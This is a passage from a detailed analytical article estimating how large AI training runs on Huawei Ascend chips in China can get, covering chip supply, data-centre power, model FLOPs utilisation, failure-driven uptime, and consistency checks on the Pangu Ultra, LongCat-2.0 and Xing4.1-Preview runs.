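Some of the extra demand may fade. The three internet companies were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rules, and Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent's overall spending may fall in 2027. But the first effects on developers were clear by early December. Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model despite its domestic data centre, and Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing could lengthen its main release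 cycle from six months to more than a year.

### Chips for the rest of the programme

A developer that owns a cluster cannot use all of it for the final training run, which may take a fifth or less of a programme's computing. That share is Cunningham's estimate, not a figure published by a Chinese developer, and it could differ widely between companies.

Cunningham's central case for training a model like Kimi K3 is 50,000 950DTs for 49 days, or 2.45 million chip-days. If that run is a fifth of the programme, the whole programme needs 12.25 million chip-days. A developer would need about 34,000 chips to finish it in a year, or 67,000 to keep to a six-month release cycle. Cunningham recommends more, 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year, which leaves room for delays and failed experiments.

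The same share limits how long a developer can devote its whole cluster to one run. A developer with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year. A fifth of that is 7.3 million, or 73 days on all 100,000 chips. A 90-day run would use about a quarter of the year's computing, so the developer would have to cut back on experiments or do more of them elsewhere.

A developer can move its other work, such as small experiments, evaluations and generating training examples, to separate groups of Nvidia, Cambricon or older Ascend chips. If it wanted the largest possible run on SMIC-made hardware, it could therefore devote well over a fifth of its 950DT time to that run. DeepSeek and Moonshot have tended to do the reverse, and Cunningham believes they still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

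### How much power one site needs

Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends arranged in about 42 CloudMatrix 384 systems would draw 23 megawatts. Dividing one by the other gives

23,000 kW / 16,000 chips ≈ 1.44 kW per chip

which includes each chip's share of the processors and networking in the supernode. Cooling and losses in the power supply come on top. The last column of the table assumes that they add 25%.

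| Chips in one place | Power for the computing equipment (MW) | With 25% for cooling and losses (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 23 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 144 | 180 |
| 160,000 | 230 | 288 |
| 256,000 | 368 | 460 |

These figures are for the 910C and may be too high for the 950DT. Cunningham estimates that the 910C uses about three times as much energy per generated token as the 950DT. If the 950DT generates tokens 25% faster than the 910C, in line with its higher memory bandwidth, it would draw about 0.6 kW, and 256,000 of them would need 154 MW before cooling. Training uses the arithmetic units more heavily than text generation does, so a training cluster would probably need between 154 MW and the 910C figure.

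In the Q&A carried by Media OutReach Newswire, Liao called 200,000 chips "a relatively conservative number" for the power system of a single Chinese data-centre campus. He gave no figure in megawatts, but if the new systems draw as much power per chip as the old ones, 1.44 kW, the equipment alone would need 288 megawatts. His remark therefore implies that a campus can supply roughly 300 megawatts or more. Liao spoke of clusters of 200,000 and 256,000 chips almost interchangeably, though the larger would need 28% more power.

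The newest sites have far more power than their chips can use. UDN reports that DeepSeek plans a gigawatt-scale site and that the 160,000 chips would fill only part of it. This is consistent with the table, which shows those chips needing less than 300 megawatts. A gigawatt could power and cool about 550,000 chips that each draw as much as a 910C. That is 1.7 times the number of 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates will be produced in 2026.

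China Mobile's planned sites would also have far more power than their chips could use. The company intends to invest 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027, spread over seven gigawatt-scale data centres, according to a headline in Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采 运营商加码智算投资* (2026). Even if it spent all the money on accelerators at the first batch's price, it would get about 175,000, or 25,000 per site. Each site would then use less than 5% of a gigawatt. A lack of power could still delay a cluster at an older site or one awaiting a new grid connection, but at sites of this size the supply of chips is the tighter limit.

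### Could the state put the chips in one project?

If each of the six or seven laboratories in Liao's forecast wanted a cluster of 200,000 chips, they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million, about four times the number of 950DTs made in 2026. Dividing the 2026 output equally would give each laboratory about 50,000, even if they used none to serve customers. This shortage is the main argument for concentrating the chips, because the government cannot get one very large run soon if it lets every laboratory build its own cluster.

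The government also has ways to gather chips for a single developer. It owns the operators, whose recent tenders could cover chips equal in number to more than a third of Huawei's 2026 output of 950DTs, and it plans the power grid that data centres depend on. A 90-day run on 100,000 chips would also use only 9 million chip-days, less than 8% of what 320,000 chips can provide in a year, and the owner could use the cluster to serve customers afterwards.

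However, the operators' chips will be spread across different cities and systems from several server makers. Sina's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026) reports that China Mobile's purchases for its centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, total just over 10,000 Ascends. Moving installed supernodes would take months, and training across the existing sites would also be difficult. The government would do better to direct new chips to one site before installation, but then customers who have already waited months would not receive their orders.

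Diverting chips from users would also be expensive. Pravda.ru estimates that a 950DT running DeepSeek's models earns about 118 yuan an hour at market prices. At that rate, taking 100,000 chips out of service for 90 days would cost up to 25 billion yuan, about as much as China Telecom's tender. The actual loss would be smaller because few chips are fully booked day and night, but DeepSeek was already short of capacity for V4 Pro and had tied a price cut to the arrival of Ascend 950 supernodes.

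A state project would need experienced engineers as well as chips, and those engineers work for competing companies. DeepSeek would rather train on Nvidia hardware while it can. If the government chose one laboratory and the run failed, the other laboratories would have lost months of experiments for nothing. Official support has so far been looser. CFi.CN reports that Guangdong province encourages buyers to prefer domestic chips, which increases demand for Ascends but does not allocate them.

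The better default assumption is therefore that the chips will be spread across several developers. Meituan has already used 50,000 domestic chips for one model, and a well-funded developer that ordered early could plausibly reserve 50,000 to 100,000 950DTs for training during 2027. A run on 256,000 before the end of that year would require Huawei to fill its SuperCluster and one developer to have all of it to itself.

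## How much of the peak speed survives in training

A developer with sole use of 100,000 Ascend chips would still get only a fraction of their peak speed. Delays within each training step lower the MFU, and failures over the weeks of training lower the uptime share. Engineers have published useful measurements of MFU on Ascend chips, but very few of uptime.

### Where a training step loses time

In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), Li, Luo and colleagues at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute divide a step into four parts:

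step time = computation + exposed communication + pipeline bubbles + other idle time

Exposed communication is data exchange that the chips cannot overlap with computation. Pipeline bubbles are periods when one stage of a pipeline waits for another. Other idle time includes stalls while a chip waits for its host CPU to send the next instruction.

Not all of the computing time is useful, either. A chip runs each training step as a series of kernels, programs that each perform one operation. Some multiply matrices at close to full speed, but others spend most of their time moving data. Chips that are short of memory also discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass, and MFU doesn't count the repeated work.

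The size of the bubbles follows from the layout of the pipeline. A developer cuts each batch into m micro-batches and sends them through p stages. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch arrives, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. If each group of chips holds v separate blocks of layers instead of one, the waits become shorter, and the idle share is

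(p − 1) / (v × m + p − 1)

Huawei's Pangu team trained a 718-billion-parameter model using 16 pipeline stages. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an idle share of 18.98% with one block per stage and 10.49% with two. With 64 micro-batches, the formula gives the same figures (15/79 and 15/143).

### From 12% to 34% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Shenzhen team post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Ascend 910Cs in a CloudMatrix 384 system. The run had an MFU of 11.67% with an open-source training recipe, and communication took 52.2% of the profiled kernel time.

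| Activity | Seconds | Share of kernel time |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor- and data-parallel communication | 19.71 | 25.2% |
| Pipeline communication | 14.95 | 19.2% |
| Expert communication | 5.91 | 7.6% |
| Other communication | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| Computation | About 37 | 47.8% |

A faster network would not remove all of this. Chips spent much of the pipeline time waiting for data from a stage that had not finished, which is a scheduling problem. Expert traffic took less than a tenth of the time, and the team credits the supernode's fast links for that.

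Only a third of the computation time went to matrix multiplication, and the matrix units were busy for roughly 65% of that third. They were doing arithmetic for about 10% of all kernel time, which is close to the reported MFU. The slowest kernel, the backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention, took 17% of computation time, but its arithmetic units were active for less than a tenth of that. The rest of the time went to collecting scattered data from memory. Another kernel, which only converts numbers between formats, ran 40,063 times in a single step.

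The team made three groups of changes, the first of which rearranged the work among the chips. Memory limits would ordinarily have forced the team to split each attention layer across four processors, but it used only two, which reduced the exchange of partial results and gave each processor larger matrices to multiply. It kept every expert whole and gave each pipeline stage several blocks of layers. It also scheduled one calculation to run while chips wait for information about where to send their tokens. The team rejected DualPipeV, a schedule that overlaps expert communication with computation, because it would have roughly doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients while saving little time.

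The second group made better use of the host CPUs. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters, keeps a precise copy of each parameter and two running averages. At 12 bytes per parameter, these take up about 19 terabytes for V4-Pro. The team stored them in the CPUs' memory and fetched them in pieces, loading the next piece while the chip updated the current one. This freed memory on the chips, which allowed larger micro-batches and less recalculation.

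In the third group, the team rewrote kernels. It combined chains of small operations so that intermediate results stayed on the chip. This cut the time for seven such chains from 10.2 seconds to 3.5. The team also built AuraKernel for the most complex kernels. AuraKernel is an AI agent that edits a kernel, tests it on a real Ascend and keeps the changes that make it faster. It sped up the backward pass of sparse attention by 21% to 24%, which saved only about 3% of computation time.

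Together the changes raised MFU to 34.22%, so a step took about a third as long. No single group of changes could have done this. If the profile represents the 11.67% baseline, kernel time had to fall from 78 seconds to about 27. Eliminating all communication would have left 37 seconds. The kernel changes listed above save about 8 more, and less recalculation and larger matrices probably account for the rest.

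The experiment was small. The team reports using 128 NPUs, Huawei's term for its accelerators, in a related run that fine-tuned the smaller V4-Flash on eight servers. That is 16 per server, but a CloudMatrix server holds eight 910Cs, and the team lists 64 GB of memory for each NPU, half of what a 910C has. It was therefore probably counting dies, two to a chip, which would make 64 chips. V4-Pro needs more, because its parameters and gradients alone fill 6.4 terabytes in 16-bit form, the memory of 50 910Cs. But even a full CloudMatrix has only 384 chips.

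### Huawei's 30%, and how it compares with Nvidia

*Pangu Ultra MoE* reports an MFU of 30.0% on a much larger system of about 6,000 Ascends, up from an initial 18.9% on about 4,000. The following sequence applies the paper's published relative gains to that 18.9% baseline.

| Change | MFU after the change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9% | – |
| Recalculating or moving selected data instead of whole layers | 21.9% | 3.0 |
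| Overlapping communication with computation | 24.3% | 2.4 |
| Reducing waits for the host CPU | 28.2% | 3.9 |
| Combining small kernels | 30.0% | 1.8 |

The largest gain came from the CPUs rather than the network. The chips eventually carried out 95% of their tensor, expert and pipeline communication while computing. The team credits a 10% relative improvement in MFU to moving busy experts between chips as the load changed.

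However, the 30% does not fit the reported throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 39 billion active parameters would need 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at that rate. That is about 56 trillion FLOP/s for each of 6,144 chips, the number that best fits the team's batch and parallelism settings. The team modelled its system on the 910B, which has a peak of 320 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, so utilization would be 14% to 17%. This estimate omits attention and a layer that predicts an additional token, which add roughly 30% to the work and raise utilization to between 18% and 23%. The team may have counted more operations than this, or divided by a lower peak.

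Estimates of the largest possible run use the same formula to convert chip time into model size, so an analyst who assumes 30% of peak speed could overstate the size of a run like Pangu's by a factor of almost two.

A smaller run kept more of the peak speed. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the video company Bilibili trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens, using 128 Ascend 910Bs for about 28 days. The formula gives 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 103 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is 26% to 32% of peak, and it already includes any time lost to failures. But the model is easy to train because its parameters, gradients and optimizer data take only about 30 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter. They fit on one 910B, so the chips need to exchange little except gradients.

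Nvidia systems have done better at larger scale. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported an MFU of 38% to 43% on up to 16,384 H100s. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives a training time of 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip averaged about 343 trillion FLOP/s. That is 35% of the H800's peak in BF16, or 17% of its peak in FP8, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic.

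| Run | Chips | Model | Reported MFU | Share of BF16 peak from 6 × N × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro post-training, 2026 | 910C, number uncertain | Mixture of experts | 34.2% | – |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, 2025 | About 6,000 910Bs | Mixture of experts | 30.0% | 14–17% |
| Index-1.9B, reported in 2026 | 128 910Bs | Dense | – | 26–32%, including stoppages |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800s | Mixture of experts | – | 35% |
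| Llama 3, 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100s | Dense | 38–43% | – |

The closest comparison is between Pangu Ultra MoE, trained on Ascends, and DeepSeek-V3, trained on Nvidia chips. Both are mixture-of-experts models with about 700 billion parameters. By the same formula, Nvidia's chips were at least twice as efficient. This supports the twofold efficiency advantage that Cunningham uses to estimate how many Ascends equal one GB300, although part of DeepSeek's lead came from using FP8.

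Huawei has probably narrowed the gap since. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that refined versions of the same methods raised MFU by a further 35% in relative terms on a smaller model. That model needed less communication between experts and none of the memory-saving measures, so the gain may not carry over to a larger one.

### What CANN leaves to the developer

CANN is Huawei's software layer for Ascend, the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA. It includes ready-made kernels, tools for writing new ones and communication libraries. CANN is unevenly optimized. In the Shenzhen profile, standard matrix multiplication already kept the chip's matrix units well occupied, but DeepSeek's newer components, such as sparse attention and its unusual connections between layers, ran slowly or broke up into thousands of tiny kernels.

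An outside developer who starts from public code may therefore get about 12% of peak speed, while a skilled team that rewrites the code can get about 34%. Each change to a model's architecture can reopen the gap. CUDA has many public code examples for programmers to copy and AI coding agents to learn from, while Ascend has far fewer. The Shenzhen team plans to release its kernels, and agents like AuraKernel may shorten the work, but a laboratory that designs its models on Nvidia chips will still have to adapt those models for Ascend.

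The alternative is to design the model around the chip. Huawei's Pangu team simulated about 10,000 configurations before choosing one with 61 layers, 256 experts and internal dimensions that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks used by the Ascend's matrix unit. In simulation, this design trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66 layers. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that actually took 17.2, because it assumed evenly spread work and perfect overlap. Huawei's simulated results for the Atlas 950 network may be too favourable for similar reasons.

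The 950DT adds another software task, since developers must learn to train on it in FP8. They cannot assume the same MFU as in BF16. Suppose an Ascend runs at 30% of its BF16 peak. At full speed, the arithmetic would take 30% of the step, and FP8 would make that part 1.89 times as fast on a 950DT. If nothing else sped up, the step would take 86% as long and MFU would fall to 18% of the FP8 peak. In practice, 8-bit numbers also reduce some of the memory traffic and communication, so the gain should be larger.

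### Why these results do not settle pre-training at 50,000 chips

A step of post-training does much the same arithmetic as a step of pre-training, so the 34% figure is relevant evidence. But it is difficult to extrapolate from it to a much larger system running for much longer.

Fifty thousand 910Cs would fill about 130 CloudMatrix systems. The tensor and expert traffic could stay within each system, as in the Shenzhen experiment, but the copies of the model would have to average their gradients over the slower network between systems. Developers can overlap much of this traffic with the backward pass if that network is fast enough. The Shenzhen experiment fit in one system, so it can't show whether the network is fast enough.

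The bubbles also grow. At 1.46 million tokens per second and 17.2 seconds per step, the Pangu run processed about 25 million tokens in each batch. If Huawei spread the same batch over eight times as many chips, or about 49,000, each pipeline would receive only eight micro-batches instead of 64. The formula then gives

15 / (2 × 8 + 15) ≈ 48%

as the idle share. That alone would cut a 30% MFU to about 17%. Halving the size of each micro-batch would reduce the idle share to 32%, but smaller micro-batches use the matrix units less efficiently. Huawei could instead enlarge the batch to 200 million tokens and keep all the chips busy. Beyond a certain size, however, a larger batch improves the model less for each token, so the run would look efficient while wasting some of its computation. Fewer pipeline stages would help too, and the larger memory of newer chips makes them easier to arrange.

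Meta's experience with scaling up Llama 3 training is mildly encouraging. When it doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s and kept the batch size the same, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) fell only from 43% to 41%.

Random delays also slow training. The Pangu team found that host CPUs fell behind at unpredictable times and the whole cluster had to wait. If each server had a one in 10,000 chance of such a delay in any step, a delay would affect 7% of steps with 768 servers of eight chips each, and 46% with 6,250 servers, enough for 50,000 chips.

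The published Ascend tests are very short by the standards of large-model training. The Shenzhen team's V4-Flash run completed 800 steps without a numerical failure, which is a good sign for the software, but it processed only about 840 million tokens. LongCat-2.0 was trained on more than 40,000 times as many. A rare fault, or a small rounding error in a rewritten kernel, could easily go unnoticed in the shorter run and still damage the longer one.

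### How often a large run stops

In synchronised training, one failed chip usually stops all the others. If failures are independent, the failure rate is proportional to the number of chips, so a cluster of 100,000 chips fails ten times as often as one of 10,000 built from the same parts.

The most useful published failure count comes from Meta's 2024 Llama 3 report. Training on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That is one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, including failures of memory, networks and software as well as processors. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would run for about five hours between failures and 100,000 chips for 30 minutes.

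The best interval between checkpoints, the saved copies from which engineers restart a run, balances the time spent saving them against the work lost at each failure. If a checkpoint takes δ minutes to save and the cluster runs for M minutes between failures, that interval is approximately

τ = √(2 × δ × M)

If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, a cluster of 10,000 chips should save one every √(2 × 1 × 304) ≈ 25 minutes, and a cluster of 100,000 should save one every √(2 × 1 × 30.4) ≈ 8 minutes.

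At the best interval, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work cost the same amount of time, about 4% each for the smaller cluster and 13% each for the larger one. After each failure the engineers also need R minutes to find the fault, replace the chip and reload the model. The uptime share is then roughly

(1 − δ/τ − τ/(2M)) × M/(M + R)

With a ten-minute restart, that gives 89% for 10,000 chips and 56% for 100,000. The next table shows how the result changes with less reliable chips or faster recovery.

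| Assumptions | 10,000 chips | 50,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 failure rate of 2024, one-minute checkpoints, ten-minute restarts | 89% | 70% | 56% |
| Twice that failure rate | 83% | 56% | 38% |
| H100 failure rate of 2024, ten-second checkpoints, three-minute restarts | 96% | 88% | 81% |

Meta reported more than 90% effective training time on its 16,384 chips, which is consistent with the formula's estimates of 85% under the first set of assumptions and 94% under the third. For very large clusters, recovering quickly from failures helps more than modest improvements in reliability. Teams can speed up recovery by copying checkpoints to the memory of neighbouring machines and keeping spare chips connected.

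### What is known about Ascend failures

There is too little public evidence about Ascend failures to replace Meta's failure rate with one for Huawei. Li, Zhang and colleagues write that Bilibili's jobs resumed "within minutes" after failures, but a cluster of 128 chips has far less to check and reload than one of 50,000. At Meta's rate, the 128-chip cluster would fail only about once every 16 days.

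Huawei claims a 70% reduction in failures but has not stated a baseline. Such a cut would make the average time between failures 3.3 times as long. If the old systems failed three times as often as Meta's, the new ones would be slightly more reliable than Meta's. If the old systems failed ten times as often, the new ones would still fail three times as often as Meta's.

Huawei's heavy use of optics is one reason to expect a higher interruption rate than Meta's. At 18 transceivers per chip, 50,000 910Cs in CloudMatrix systems would have 900,000 transceivers. Not every optical fault stops a run, since the network can reroute data. The Atlas 950's spare chips should also shorten restarts if the software can switch to them automatically. Huawei has not published results from a long training run showing how well this works.

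### Ranges for MFU and uptime

The following values are for a mixture-of-experts model trained on 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend chips. They are judgements based on smaller runs, because no detailed measurement exists at that scale.

For BF16, the low MFU value of 15% matches what the standard formula gives for the Pangu run's throughput, and is slightly above what the Shenzhen team got from public code. The high value of 35% is for a case where a developer maintains the Shenzhen team's result across more than a hundred supernodes, which would equal DeepSeek-V3's efficiency on Nvidia chips. The middle value of 25% reflects better software than Huawei had in 2025 and some loss from the larger scale.

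If FP8 sped up only the arithmetic on the 950DT, these values would become 9%, 15% and 22% of the higher peak. Because 8-bit data also reduces traffic, 10%, 18% and 25% are more reasonable. The middle value, 18%, is close to the 17% DeepSeek achieved on H800s.

The uptime values lie between the 50,000-chip and 100,000-chip results in the failure table. The low value assumes twice Meta's failure rate. The middle and high values assume Meta's rate, the middle with ordinary recovery and the high with fast recovery.

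| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU in BF16 | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| MFU in FP8 | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Uptime share | 45% | 65% | 85% |
| Share of BF16 peak over the whole run | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Share of FP8 peak over the whole run | 5% | 12% | 21% |

The middle BF16 result falls within Cunningham's range of 12% to 22.5%. The full range here is wider because the low end combines two unfavourable assumptions and the high end combines two favourable ones. Those assumptions are partly linked, since a team able to triple its MFU is also more likely to recover quickly from failures. A developer's first run on a new cluster is more likely to fall in the lower half of the range, and its second or third in the upper half.

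## The largest runs completed on Chinese accelerators

The two largest training runs documented on Chinese accelerators took about 10^25 FLOP each, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. Huawei described the first, for its Pangu Ultra model, in April 2025. The Chinese delivery company Meituan announced the second, for LongCat-2.0, in June 2026. Nearly everything known about these runs comes from the companies themselves, but outsiders can check whether the published figures are consistent with each other.

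### Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascends

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, so it uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Huawei's Pangu team trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens, according to *Pangu Ultra* (2025). The standard formula gives

6 × 1.35 × 10^11 × 1.32 × 10^13 ≈ 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP

The team says the run took about 29% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train that model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so 29% would be about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

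The cluster had 8,192 Ascends with 64 GB of memory each, eight to a server, which matches the 910B. The team trained 128 copies of the model, each spread over 64 chips in eight pipeline stages. For most of the run, a batch contained 2,048 texts, or 16 per copy. With those numbers, the pipeline formula implies that chips sit idle 30.4% of the time (7/23) if each stage holds one block of layers, and 6.8% (7/103) if it holds six. The paper reports 30.45% and 6.8%. The reported batch size, layout and idle time are therefore consistent with one another, though this doesn't prove that the run took place.

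The reported MFU is harder to accept. The team reported 43% after tuning the pipeline and more than 52% after combining kernels. One combined kernel splits a matrix multiplication into pieces so the chip can send one piece while calculating the next. Dense models are easier to train efficiently than mixture-of-experts models, but 52% is well above the 38% to 43% that Meta reported for a dense model on Nvidia's H100s. Huawei's reported 30% for the later Pangu Ultra MoE was well above what that run's throughput implied, so the 52% may also be too high.

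The paper's main account of the run doesn't include how long it took. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) notes that Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B. Estimates of the chip's BF16 peak range from 295 trillion FLOP/s, in *Ascend to Science* (2026), to about 400 trillion. Across that range, the run would have taken 73 to 98 days without interruptions at 52% MFU, or five to seven months at 25%.

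The team also reports no loss spikes during the run. These are sudden jumps in the model's error that can do lasting damage. Very deep models are prone to them, and Pangu Ultra has 94 layers. To prevent them, the team rescaled the data both before and after each part of a layer and started training with smaller parameter values. In a test on a 13-billion-parameter model, this design avoided the large spikes that occurred with the standard one. The method would work on any chip, so the lack of spikes is evidence of a sound model design as well as of stable hardware.

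### LongCat-2.0 on a reported 50,000 chips

LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters. Some of its experts return their input unchanged, and the router sends them easy tokens such as punctuation marks. The number of active parameters therefore varies from 33 billion to 56 billion and averages about 48 billion. At 35 trillion tokens, that average gives Cunningham's total of about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The true total is probably somewhat higher. Meituan says it used more than 35 trillion tokens, including hundreds of billions in texts of up to a million tokens. The formula also leaves out attention, which takes more compute as texts get longer.

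This estimate doesn't depend on the number of chips, which is less certain. Reuters reported on 30 June 2026 that a statement on LongCat's official WeChat account gave a figure of 50,000 domestic chips and described the model as trained from scratch. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says Meituan never officially stated the number, and cites other reports of between about 10,000 and 60,000. Reuters attributes its figure directly to the company, so 50,000 is the best available figure. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the description published with the model, mentions only "AI ASIC superpods", meaning supernodes of specialised AI chips.

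According to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*, memory was the main bottleneck because each accelerator had less than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take about 26 terabytes of memory, enough to fill 400 accelerators of 64 GB each, not counting activations.

Meituan divided the training work in six ways at once. One splits up a 135-billion-parameter table of recurring token sequences, which lets the model look up some patterns instead of calculating them. The company reports that grouping the machines into supernodes raised pre-training throughput by about 30%.

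Meituan says the run finished without a rollback, so engineers never had to discard training and return to an earlier version of the model. They could still have restarted many times after hardware failures. Cunningham says the safeguards included calculations that give exactly the same result each time, which makes faults easier to trace, and systems that detect random errors in memory. He considers Meituan's account technically feasible but notes that outsiders can't verify it.

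### How long the LongCat run took

Meituan has not published the length of the run. Cunningham's estimate of 33 days fits a 910B with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s, an MFU of 30% and uptime of about 57%, the middle of his range. The next table shows the run length for each chip across the MFU and uptime ranges for large Ascend clusters. It includes the 910C because each one contains two dies, and Meituan may have counted dies or whole chips.

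| What the 50,000 accelerators were | Days at 15% MFU, 45% uptime | Days at 25% MFU, 65% uptime | Days at 35% MFU, 85% uptime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910Bs with a peak of 295 trillion FLOP/s | 117 | 49 | 27 |
| 910Bs with a peak of 400 trillion FLOP/s | 86 | 36 | 20 |
| Single dies in 25,000 910Cs | 89 | 37 | 20 |
| Whole 910Cs | 44 | 18 | 10 |

XYZ Labs cites a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of more than 30%. At 30% MFU and 65% uptime, the run would take 31 days on 50,000 910C dies. About a month is therefore a reasonable estimate, unless Meituan had 50,000 whole 910Cs, which have two dies each.

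Meituan's figure of "millions of accelerator-hours" for pre-training fits these estimates less well. Cunningham's 1.7 million accelerator-days are about 41 million hours, and even the fastest case in the table takes 12 million. Finishing in under 10 million hours would have required each accelerator to average more than 280 trillion useful FLOP/s, including all stoppages. That is 36% of a whole 910C's peak, which is better than any published result for a large mixture-of-experts run on Ascends, so Meituan was probably using "millions" loosely.

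### Which chip trained LongCat-2.0

Cunningham concludes that Meituan's accelerators were probably 910Bs, or something comparable, because they had less than 80 GB of memory and a 910C has 128 GB. But 128 GB is the total for the 910C package, which Zuo and colleagues describe as two identical dies, each with its own connections to the network. *Ascend to Science* lists 64 GB for each die. Engineers often treat a die as a separate accelerator, as the Shenzhen team that post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably did. According to BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*, a Meituan paper on training software confirms about 60 GB per accelerator, which would fit either a 910B or one die of a 910C.

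XYZ Labs reports that Chinese commentators inferred that the accelerators were 910Cs from their 64 GB of memory per die and network links of 200 gigabits per second. This evidence is inconclusive because the Pangu Ultra cluster, which probably used 910Bs, had the same amount of memory per accelerator and the same link speed between servers.

The cluster's layout is more informative. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* reports that Meituan arranged its machines in supernodes of up to 48, with a fast network inside each supernode and conventional Ethernet-based links between them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C, also has 48 servers. In the Pangu Ultra cluster, by contrast, the fast network joined only the eight chips within a server.

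Other details point to Huawei. XYZ Labs mentions Meituan's work on errors in HCCL, Huawei's communication library for Ascend. It credits the LongCat project with cutting daily failures by more than 70% and raising MFU by a factor of 1.5. Cunningham attributes the same two improvements to Huawei, so Meituan and Huawei may have been describing the same cluster.

The chip is therefore more likely the 910C, with Meituan counting each die as an accelerator. If so, the cluster had about 25,000 910Cs in 65 or more CloudMatrix systems, and Huawei's 2025 shipments could easily have supplied them. Meituan has not confirmed this, and the 48-machine supernode could come from another Chinese supplier.

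### Xing4.1-Preview and the changes made for the 910C

China Telecom has been much more open about its hardware. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a technical paper from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters (17 billion active) on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs in a larger production cluster. China Telecom formally released the model as Xing4.1-Preview on 4 December 2026, according to ITHome's *中国电信发布星辰大模型 Xing4.1-Preview，基于国产芯片、框架完成训练*.

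The paper's summary of the run doesn't include a token count, so any estimate of the total compute depends on an assumed one. With 15 trillion tokens, the number reported for the company's previous generation of models, the run would have taken 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. With LongCat's 35 trillion, it would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of LongCat's total. At an MFU of 25% and 65% uptime, 8,192 whole 910Cs would have needed 17 days for the smaller total and 40 for the larger.

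The engineers fitted the model to the chip's strengths. The 910C is good at multiplying large matrices, but its vector units and memory bandwidth are more limited. Every layer adds work, such as normalisation and routing, that relies on those weaker parts, so the team compared a 60-layer model with one of 45 wider layers. Both have the same number of routed-expert parameters, but the wider model sends each token to eight experts instead of six. It trained about 10% faster despite doing a third more arithmetic in those experts, because more of its work consists of large matrix multiplications and less of small steps between layers.

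China Telecom also split every layer's parameters among the chips in a supernode. This avoided the idle time caused by pipeline parallelism, which assigns successive layers to different groups of chips. Just before running a layer, the chips collected the parameters they needed over the fast network, then discarded them afterwards. Each supernode trained its own copy of the model, so only gradients had to cross the slower network between supernodes, and the chips sent them while still calculating.

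On a test cluster of 1,024 processors, this cut the time for a training step from 36.4 seconds with a simple four-stage pipeline to 31.8 seconds. A better pipeline schedule had cut it only to 34.2 seconds.

The next improvement was to Muon, the optimizer, which needs a whole matrix of parameters to calculate an update. At first, every chip that held part of a matrix repeated the same calculation. The team instead assigned each matrix to one chip, which sent the others their shares of the result, and step time fell to 28.9 seconds. In separate tests, choosing more carefully which results to recalculate saved a further 6.9%, and rearranging part of the backward pass in sparse attention saved 15.2%.

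Each step in these tests processed 16 texts of 262,144 tokens and took 28.9 seconds. The standard formula therefore gives only about 14 trillion useful FLOP/s per processor, less than 4% of the peak speed of even a single 910C die. The formula leaves out attention, which takes much more computation at this length, so the figure isn't comparable with the MFUs of other runs. At the same speed per processor, 8,192 processors would need about 150 days to train on 15 trillion tokens in texts this long. China Telecom probably used much shorter texts for most of the run, as Huawei did for Pangu Ultra.

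For larger clusters, the change to the pipeline matters most. Spreading the Pangu Ultra MoE batch over about 49,000 chips would leave them idle for almost half of each step, and China Telecom's method removes that idle time. Larger clusters still need bigger batches, because each additional copy of the model needs its own share of the texts. China Telecom has tested the method on up to 8,192 chips, a sixth of the number Meituan reports. The lab says it is also training a model with a trillion parameters.

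### Other runs on Chinese chips

Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came out in January 2024.

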